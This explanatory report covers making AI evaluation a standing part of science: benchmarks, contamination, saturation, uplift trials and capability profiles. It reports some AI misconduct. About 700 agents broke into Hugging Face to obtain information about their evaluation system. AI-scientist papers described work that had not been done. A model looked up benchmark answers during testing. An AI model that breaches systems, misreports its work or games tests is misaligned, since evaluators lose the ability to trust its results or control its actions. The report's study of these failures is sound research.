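# Making the evaluation of AI systems a standing part of scientific research

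## What does it mean to make AI evaluation a standing part of science?

Research groups now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search literature, write analysis code, propose hypotheses and run experiments. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do by giving it defined tasks under stated conditions and scoring the results. Most evaluations of AI for research come either from the companies that build the systems or from academic teams that publish a test once and then turn to other work. By contrast, scientific fields calibrate and compare many of their other tools on a schedule, through dedicated bodies. Making AI evaluation a standing part of science would mean doing the same for AI systems, so that the results stay current and somebody acts on them.

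Suppose a neuroimaging group that studies Alzheimer's disease must decide whether an AI system may analyse its data. It would first want to know whether the system can do the processing at all. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 56 neuroimaging tasks, each given once with a protocol naming the tools, steps and settings, and once with only the scientific goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came top in both versions, scoring 0.994 out of 1 with the protocol and 0.949 without it. A group that must keep patient data on its own machines would need an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The best open-weight scores were lower, at 0.845 with the protocol and 0.658 without it.

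On those numbers, a group with a good protocol and access to the strongest model might well say yes, but the rest of the study gives it reason to hesitate. Zhong and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra unfiltered tables from a large Alzheimer's cohort, together with 36 claims based on published studies, and asked whether the data supported each claim, contradicted it or left it open. In all 18 runs, the code reproduced the reported numbers and passed predefined checks for data-handling errors. Yet each model matched the experts' conclusion in only 79 of 108 judgments (73.1%). Opus 5.5 tended to be overconfident, giving a definite verdict 18 times when the experts found the evidence insufficient. GPT-6 Astra tended to be too cautious, judging the evidence insufficient 22 times when the experts thought it supported a definite verdict.

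Rerunning the code, the check most laboratories would use, catches none of these errors. The group might sensibly let the system execute the protocol and have its own staff draw the conclusions. The evidence for even this arrangement is limited, since the judgment test covered two models and three studies of a single cohort.

The group would also need to know how far a result depends on the particular run, because one analysis that looks sound is weaker evidence than the group might suppose. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), large numbers of AI analysts tested one hypothesis on one dataset and reached a range of defensible answers, much as independent human teams do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that adding AI reviewers does not remove this variation, and that where the analysts did converge, they seemed to be imitating exemplary papers. The variation also makes it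 possible to steer the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts with opposing personas reached opposite conclusions, and neither AI nor human reviewers found a major methodological error in their analyses.

### The basic terms

In this report, an *AI system* means a model together with its tools, instructions, memory and computing budget. Opus 5.5 with a protocol and Opus 5.5 without one are two systems that use the same model, and they are scored separately. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the 56 tasks above, used to compare systems.

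The *harness* is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and records its answers. The choice of harness can change a model's score. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested coding agents on converting eight sets of mouse brain recordings into a common format. With a different harness, OpenAI's model did worse, while Anthropic's showed no significant change.

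*Ground truth* is the independently established answer against which an evaluator scores an output. For a processed brain image, it can be a reference image made with recorded commands. Establishing ground truth for a scientific claim takes more work. One NIBench claim held that healthy volunteers with both amyloid and tau, two proteins that mark Alzheimer's disease, progress to dementia faster than volunteers with neither. Six of the 36 volunteers with both proteins progressed, compared with two of the 342 with neither, and all 16 versions of the reference analysis supported the claim, so the experts labelled it supported. GPT-6 Astra called it undetermined three times out of three. Abram (2026) points out in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* that reliable ground truth is often missing for novel research problems.

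A *held-out set* is test material that evaluators keep from developers and out of training data. A smaller experiment within NIBench, in which models wrote themselves reusable notes after practising on 28 of the tasks, shows why such a set is useful. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.726 to 0.976 on those tasks but fell from 0.821 to 0.798 on the 28 it had not seen.

*Contamination* is a system's exposure, before or during a test, to the answers or to material that reveals them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports a reanalysis of published finance papers by AI agents. It acknowledges that the models had probably seen most of the papers in training and that the study could not distinguish recall from fresh analysis. Zhong and colleagues tried to measure contamination by asking for verdicts on claims without supplying any data. Opus 5.5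 still got 59.3% right, compared with 73.1% with the data. Prior knowledge may explain the result without data, or the wording of the claims may have given the answers away, and the control cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The task or the metric can fail to reflect the phenomenon. In one of Zhang and Branson's runs, the agent averaged neural activity over time windows so coarse that much of the signal's dynamics vanished, and its score rose above the human expert's. *What AI Benchmarks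 Actually Measure* (2026) describes the problem in a whole benchmark, a test of social bias on which model rankings track rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they track rankings on other bias tests.

*Saturation* occurs when scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures it with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading systems become indistinguishable. The version of NIBench with protocols is already near saturation for closed-weight models, which are available only through their developers. All eleven of these models scored between 0.935 and 0.994, and on 56 tasks a gap of that size is smaller than two standard errors.

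### Three kinds of system

The neuroimaging group was considering a general assistant. Other research decisions involve very different AI systems, and evidence that is sufficient for one kind can be nearly worthless for another. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes several overlapping classes of scientific AI, but three are enough for questions of evidence.

A *narrow predictor* answers one type of question in one format. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and predicts its structure; a weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts a later one. People fix the problem and the measure of success in advance, and an experiment or a later weather observation eventually provides the correct answer. This makes a *prospective blind test* possible, as in CASP, the long-running trial of protein structure prediction. Predictors submit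 their predictions before they or the assessors know the answer, and the assessors score them without knowing who made them. A user can learn most of what matters about a narrow predictor from its average error over many such cases, broken down by type of case.

A *general assistant* is a language model with tools that takes on many jobs under human direction. It has no single error rate, because an assistant that is good at finding papers may still be poor at statistics. Good scores on separate steps also don't guarantee a sound result. *DISCERN* (2026) explains that a local error can pass from data preparation through analysis into the conclusion. Zhang and Branson's agents got most individual steps right, but in their initial evaluation only 11 of 48 runs passed every outcome check. Results also depend on who uses the assistant, so evaluation calls for an *uplift trial*, an experiment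 comparing people who work with a system with people who work without it. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. A laboratory choosing an assistant therefore needs evidence from its own tasks, carried out from start to finish with people like its own staff.

An *AI scientist* is a system meant to carry out the whole research cycle, from hypothesis to written result. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built one that wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference. Such peer review mostly assesses the text, which is what these systems do best. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a study of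 936 agents whose papers outscored human preprints on experimental rigour in a blind comparison. The study also found that running the agents' code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they assessed only the text.

In a harder trial, Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems written by specialists at US national laboratories. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions and that about 114 failed research integrity checks, mostly because they described work the system had not done. The exact counts deserve some caution because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was one of the nine systems, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

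King proposes that evaluators specify the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result, then test the claim by independent experiment or proof. He also wants a full log of human interventions, because experts who correct a system's reasoning without reporting it can make the system look more autonomous than it is. How fast such evidence can accumulate depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

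### Who decides, and what

Five kinds of decision-maker could use such results, and they need different things from them.

| Decision-maker | What it decides | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Which system to use for a task, and how much of the output to check by hand | Error rates for that task, step by step |
| University or laboratory | Which systems staff may use, and on which data | An *acceptance test*: a trial on the institution's own tasks before it allows a system into use |
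| Funder | What grant holders must report, and which tests and test data to pay for | Comparisons across systems and fields; uplift trials |
| Journal | What authors must disclose and deposit, and whether reviewers rerun the code | Which errors a rerun catches and a reading misses |
| Standards body | What counts as a valid test, and how to report one | Agreement between laboratories, for instance from *proficiency testing*, in which many laboratories receive the same samples and an organiser scores their answers against a reference value |

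The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, has suggested that funders could ask for reproducibility checklists in grant applications, journals and institutions could give credit for failed results, and policy makers could oblige companies to release the benchmarks and training data behind industry-led research. These measures would make AI-based research easier to check, but none would make a decision depend on how well a system scored.

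Funders also use AI to help select grants and analyse their portfolios, as covered in a handbook introduced in the Research on Research Institute's *AI is changing research funding*. In that work AI judges research, which is a separate subject. Testing for dangerous capabilities, meaning how far a system could help someone do serious harm, is also separate, but it overlaps with scientific evaluation wherever the dangerous skill is an ordinary scientific one. For example, DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and the best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. That score could be read as a measure of both usefulness to chemists and security risk.

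### Five parts of an institution

In this report, evaluation is *institutionalised* when it has a mandate, lasting funding, custody of the test material, a published procedure, and a decision that depends on the result. A *standing programme* is an evaluation effort with a lasting mandate, budget, staff and procedure. It has most of what institutionalised evaluation requires, but it may still lack secure test material or anyone who acts on its findings.

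The mandate gives some body the job of testing and the authority to do it. Preferably, a different body builds the systems. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) draws on organisational theory to argue for separating the production of work from its evaluation. A published procedure lets outsiders repeat the test or dispute it. Custody used to mean keeping the test questions from developers, but now they also have to be kept from the systems being tested. Törnberg recalls that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain information about the evaluation system. The link to a decision matters because, as he notes from organisational sociology, formal structures can differ from what people do. For example, a laboratory could test every system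 on schedule and still buy the ones its staff already preferred, regardless of the results.

HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021, shows what happens to a benchmark without lasting funding. Its procedure was public and it was widely used, but it was a fixed set with no permanent budget for writing harder problems as models improved. Within a few years the leading systems had nearly identical scores, so the test could no longer help anyone choose between them. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, the older ones more often. Keeping the test data private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to be sure. Saturation can be good news, since it may mean that systems have mastered the task, but someone must then replace the test, and do so again with each generation of models. NIBench could lose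 its usefulness too, because research grants paid for it and they don't require anyone to run it on the models that the neuroimaging group will be choosing between next year.

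## How can a system's ability to do scientific work be tested?

NIBench gives a model a task and compares the output with a reference. Evaluators also use five other designs, which range from written questions to experiments with people in a laboratory. The closer a design comes to real research, the more each result tends to cost and the fewer results an evaluator can collect. Some evaluators combine several designs, as Argonne National Laboratory does in its EAIRA method.

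| Design | What evaluators score | Main cost | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank | Answers, against a key | Writing and renewing questions | Whether the system can carry out the work |
| Tasks with checkable outputs | Code, files and numbers | Building tasks and running agents | Whether it would choose a worthwhile task |
| Simulated world with hidden rules | Conclusions about a rule or cause | Building a faithful world | Whether the skill carries over to a laboratory |
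| Prospective blind test | Predictions, against a later result | Measurement and waiting | Whether it can pose the question |
| Blind expert review | Quality of a finished paper | Expert time | Whether the claims are true |
| Uplift trial | Difference between people with and without the system | Participants, facilities and months of work | Effects on other people, with other tasks or newer models |

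### Question banks

Experts write questions and an answer key, software gives the questions to the system, and a program or another model compares the replies with the key. Writing good questions takes most of the effort. Once they are written, an evaluator can test each new model on thousands of them.

Princeton's *SciConBench* had about 9,190 questions in August 2026, each with a conclusion written by experts. The agent searches the web and writes its own conclusion, while the harness blocks access to the expert one. The score, a factual F1, combines how much of the agent's conclusion is correct with how much of the expert conclusion the agent recovers. The best agent in the preprint scored 0.337 out of 1. Princeton adds new questions every month, which are less likely to have appeared in training data. It tracks results on these and on a fixed core set, which makes scores comparable over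 time.

A good benchmark score is evidence that a system can find or recall existing knowledge and state it correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that common biology benchmarks cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. They leave out manual skill, and their questions use technical terms that a novice might not know to use.

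### Tasks with checkable outputs

In one test design, the agent receives data, tools and a goal, and a program checks the files it produces. Princeton HAL's *ScienceAgentBench* has 102 such tasks, drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers and validated by experts. Its scoring covers the program the agent writes, the result of running it and the cost (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*).

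Terminal-Bench-Science is a newer benchmark with tasks from researchers' own work. The Terminal-Bench team accepts only tasks with concrete outputs, such as numerical results or statistical fits, and excludes hypothesis generation and literature review. It wanted leading models to complete only 10–20% of the tasks at release, but models now score well above that. On the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% of the 70 tasks in version 0.1 (±3.2 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 completes 63.3% (±3.3). Both models date from September 2026. The margins overlap, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. Each result cost nearly $5,000 to produce. The team plans regular releases that add tasks and retire the ones agents have mastered.

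Reproducing a whole published study is a harder version of the same test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading agents score below 20% on such tasks, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that they mostly failed to reproduce results in machine learning. Both sources predate the two models at the top of the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, so they may understate what current agents can do.

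When an agent reworks a published result, scoring it by its distance from the published number penalizes improvement and gives full marks for copying the number. *Scientist World* (2026) rules out such scores. If the original paper reports an accuracy of 0.87, an agent that reaches 0.95 must score higher than one that matches the paper, and an agent that reaches 0.80 must score lower. This rule suits tests of whether agents can improve on earlier work, but testing whether they can confirm it still requires a measure of agreement.

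Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it favours qualities that a program can measure. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for materials and battery research, scores 2,645 hypotheses with fixed formulas in under 90 seconds on a standard processor. A language-model judge would cost an estimated $150–$400 per run and give less consistent scores. However, the benchmark's main score leaves out scientific soundness and falsifiability, which a language model judges in an optional module.

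Success on these tasks shows that an agent can carry out work that someone else has specified. Zheng and colleagues warn that a successful run can still hide weak use of evidence or code that departs from the plan. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent chooses problems, because the benchmark's makers chose them.

### Simulated worlds with hidden rules

In a simulated world, the agent has to decide what to measure. Designers write a hidden rule, such as an equation linking several quantities, and let the agent run a limited number of experiments. The simulator returns readings, the agent proposes a rule, and the evaluator compares it with the true one. The designers know the exact answer and can make sure it appears in no published paper. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has such a hidden-world benchmark. King recommends that benchmarks include calibration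 drift, contaminated samples and instrument failures, to test whether a system detects when its assumptions no longer hold.

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it, so success there may not carry over to a laboratory. Wan and Zhu (2026) try to narrow this gap with *TwinLab-Bench*, which uses real laboratory records. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 52 tasks from the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering. For most tasks, they cut a laboratory's record at a chosen point. The agent receives the notebooks, raw data and interim conclusions from before the cut, and the hidden answer comes from the rest of the record. In one task, a protein reading turned out to come from the soap in a buffer solution rather than from the cells.

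The agent describes its experiments in ordinary language, and a second AI agent stands in for the laboratory. If the record contains the measurement, the second agent returns it. Otherwise it runs a program, built mostly from the same laboratory's data, that estimates the reading under nearby conditions. Every request uses part of a budget, which for most tasks is one to three times what the expert route in the record required. A judge model then scores the agent's report. It gives credit for reaching the right conclusion and for basing it on evidence collected during the run, and a report that misses full credit on any core item scores zero.

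Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The others scored between 5.4 and 31.7. Wan and Zhu also replayed the expert route through each task, which averaged 97.8. That score confirms that the tasks are solvable, but it is not a human score, because the route comes from a record in which the answer was already known. Opus 5.5's most common error of judgment was to accept an explanation without running an experiment that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

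These scores depend on how accurately the stand-in laboratory reproduces real results. Wan and Zhu checked this by replaying requests that real laboratories had made. The full system departed from the record on 2% of them, compared with 41% for a language model given only the task description. In the agents' own runs, 76% of the results came from the record or from programs calibrated on the same laboratory's data. When Wan and Zhu substituted other plausible estimates in six tasks, most conclusions stayed the same. Running the stand-in laboratory and the judge adds about $55 to the cost of the whole benchmark, so evaluators can repeat the test far more often than they could repeat the experiments. A high score would be good evidence that an agent can choose informative experiments on problems like these, but not that it can handle equipment or cope with effects nobody recorded.

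### Prospective blind tests

Organisers of a prospective blind test, such as CASP, choose questions whose answers are not yet available, set a deadline, and have assessors score the anonymous predictions once an experiment or later observation has settled each question. This timing guards against contamination. King contrasts such tests with the rediscovery of a known law, which may already be in the system's training data. Restricting a system to knowledge from before a certain date helps, but that material can still contain traces of later work.

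If the predictions include probabilities, evaluators can also test calibration, or how well stated confidence matches actual success. King recommends proper scoring rules, under which honest probabilities get the best expected score. One such rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a compound has a 70% chance of binding to its target. A system that states 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while one that states 1 has an expected score of 0.30. A count of right and wrong answers would treat the two predictions alike.

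The test mainly requires measurements and time to wait for them. It gives strong evidence of a system's accuracy on new cases of the same type, but little evidence of its ability to do the rest of research, because the organisers choose the questions and a system can make a correct prediction without having a correct explanation.

### Blind expert review

A finished paper has no answer key, so evaluators rely on expert judgment. They ask specialists to rate or compare anonymized papers, either by humans and AI systems or by several AI systems. On ScienceArena, a platform introduced in *OmniScientist* (2025), experts see two anonymous outputs and vote for the better one on rigour and novelty. The platform converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. In the usual Elo formula, system A's expected share of wins against system B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is a system's rating,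 so a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The ratings only rank the systems against each other, so the top system's work could still be poor.

Conference peer review already provides a version of this test, and developers have used it. Sakana AI's accepted paper was one of three the company submitted to a workshop's double-blind review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to treat such acceptances cautiously. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

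A favourable review shows that a paper, as written, met its reviewers' standards. It doesn't establish that the findings are true. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line.

### Authors judge AI work on their own unpublished questions

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central research question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online or in its training data. Kirgis and colleagues gave up blinding to get reviewers who knew the exact question. These reviewers know the answer and know that an AI system wrote the work they are grading, so this is not a prospective blind test.

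The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One examined the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other sought a way to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with web access, a virtual machine, paid time on graphics processors and $3,000 of model credit. Each had six days, including a 24-hour extension.

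The authors rejected both results, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and resolved all but one of the technical faults they met, so the engineering was not the problem. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

The agents did poorly at deciding what to do next. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the hypotheses after weak results and wrote up the negative findings. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unused.

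Kirgis and colleagues then gave the task on tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent did better in finding a real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and repeated most of the earlier failures. The weakness is therefore unlikely to come from one model or harness alone.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested whether agents could judge their own work. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. That agrees with the human verdict, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same results. The researchers acknowledge that they would need some good papers to tell the difference.

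The study supports only the narrow conclusion that two well-funded systems could do the engineering for two open research questions but could not produce answers experts would accept. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the graders, who were also co-authors of the evaluation, may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The study also had no comparison group of people working for six days on the same budget, so it measured the agents against a publication standard rather than against what people could do in that time. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. Each new case will need an unpublished paper, willing authors and days of expert reading.

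### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, evaluators randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system and give both groups the same tasks. Assessors then measure the results without knowing who had access to the system. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in results too large to attribute to chance is evidence that access caused it.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind with novices in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with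 safety filters off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, but nobody received laboratory protocols or technical help.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

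The interval covers the true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. At the low end, access to the models would cut the completion rate to about a quarter of the control group's, and at the high end it would multiply the rate by 2.6. The trial therefore does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues designed it to detect a rise in completion from 18.8% without the models to 40.4% with them. That ratio of about 2.1 lies inside the interval, so the trial does not exclude even that effect. The data do make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase in completion, unlikely, but nine completions in total are too few to settle much more.

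The results for partial progress were slightly more favourable to language models. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the success ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so a modest benefit is plausible but not established.

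The participants' records suggest why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more completions. The models often gave wrong answers on molecular cloning, and 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and gained access to GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only in August 2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a gap of 12 points or more on a general index of model capability as a failure to represent current systems. Hong and colleagues chose leading models, but a trial on this scale takes long enough for its results to become outdated. It also took more than 22,000 hours of participants'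 time, so nobody could repeat it for every new release.

Results from novices do not carry over to trained researchers, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. A trial that compares only people working alone with people using AI also cannot show whether the system would do better without the person. King distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI outperforms a person alone, from synergy, in which the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Testing for synergy requires a third group in which the AI system works alone.

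### A capability profile instead of one score

Because these designs measure different things, King proposes that evaluators report a capability profile that has a separate entry for each quality and states the limits on where the system works. Six of the fourteen qualities he lists are the most relevant to deciding whether to use a system for research.

| Entry | Evidence | Where it can come from |
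|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Independent experiment, observation or proof | Checkable tasks; prospective blind tests |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with actual success | Prospective blind tests |
| Novelty | Search of earlier papers, patents and databases | Expert review of finished work |
| Human intervention | A log of who did what, with the importance of each step | Any design, if evaluators keep the log |
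| Cost | Resources for the whole job, compared with people and simpler methods | Any design that includes a comparison |
| Reproducibility | Repetition with other instruments, operators and analyses | Several sites running the same test |

King argues that a single score would hide important trade-offs, since a system can be highly autonomous and still do weak science. The number of human interventions can also mislead. Kirgis and colleagues report intervening three times, to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. None of these interventions supplied a scientific idea, whereas one decisive suggestion from an expert could have changed the result. *MLReplicate* (2026) reports cost alongside quality, because a marginally better output may not be worth ten times the money and extensive human correction.

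The main objection is that a profile is harder to act on. A laboratory that can license only one system needs a ranking, and the profile's entries may favor different systems. In the profiles published with *DISCERN*, Claude Opus 5 scores 71 for its judgment of clean data and 41 for valid novelty, while GPT-6 Astra scores 42 and 67. Opus 5 comes out slightly ahead if the two scores are weighted equally, but GPT-6 Astra does if novelty counts for 60%. Even averaging the scores is questionable, because they are meant for comparing models within a row.

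One response is to combine the entries by a published rule. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades AI agents on many capabilities, some of which act as gates, and derives one headline level. The level is easy to use, but it can depend heavily on the documents the judges receive, which a buyer who saw only the level would not know. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on levels was 0.79 when the documents stayed the same and 0.09 when they changed.

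Minimum standards are a better answer for most institutions. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) treats novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance as all necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. An institution can apply the same logic when it uses a profile to make a decision. The neuroimaging group could require a minimum level of correctness on its own protocol, limit the number of human corrections, and choose the cheapest system that meets both conditions. It could ignore novelty, because its staff would draw the conclusions. A group looking for new hypotheses would apply different minimums to the same profile.

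This works only if somebody has measured the relevant entries. Novelty is a common gap, because the existing checks examined in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) return a pass or a fail with reasons, not a claim-by-claim comparison with earlier papers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) checks the documentation of a benchmark result against 28 fields and counts the missing ones. A capability profile could mark its untested entries in the same way, so that a buyer knows which tests to run before relying on the system.

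## Why are published benchmark scores not enough for research decisions?

Published scores are a natural starting point for a laboratory filling in a capability profile, because they are free, cover recent models, and are plentiful for mathematics and programming. In 2026, however, several organisations that build or use the best-known benchmarks reported faults large enough to change what the scores mean. These faults were in the questions, the software around the model, the scoring rule, or the choice of which results to show.

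### Faulty questions and tests

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The model being tested submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the answer against a key. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the final figure was 42%, and the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

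In Tier 4, the hardest part, the errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a system that solved all 50 problems correctly would have scored 62%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised scores for all models but left the rankings mostly unchanged. The old scores could therefore still help someone choose between models, but they were much less useful for deciding whether any model was good enough, which a laboratory often has to do first.

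The programming benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a bug reported in open-source software and runs hidden tests on its repair. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. For example, one problem's tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

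The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, equal to about 82 problems or 16% of the full set. The true total could be higher because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, and such an audit is likely to miss tests lenient enough to pass a bad fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then the leading pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count. Some of those passes must therefore have come on broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of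 the answer.

### Answers within the system's reach

Models may already know some of the answers, because both versions of SWE-bench draw on public software projects. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the reference repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen material from some of the tasks before, but not how much that raised their scores.

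A later test of SWE-bench Pro comes closer to measuring the effect. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined the transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In 63% of its successful repairs, the model had found the fix in the project's version history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures imply that the model had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks. Since its score fell by only 14 points, it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, but readers could not have known that from the original score.

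Researchers met an older form of this problem in models they built themselves. *Data leakage* occurs when information about the test cases gets into a model's training. For example, a researcher might fill the gaps in a dataset with averages taken over all its rows, and only then set some rows aside for testing. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 earlier reviews that had found errors in 329 papers across 17 fields. One review of radiology found problems in all 62 papers, and one in neuropsychiatry found them in 53 of 100. The peer-reviewed version (2023) gives a lower total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on the project's website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include only known cases and grow as more people look, so they don't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole.

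Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper that claimed this advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers without the code and data.

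Code and data are no longer enough to verify a benchmark score when the model comes from a company. A laboratory cannot check the developer's training data for test answers, and an agent with internet access can look answers up during the test.

### One model, two harnesses

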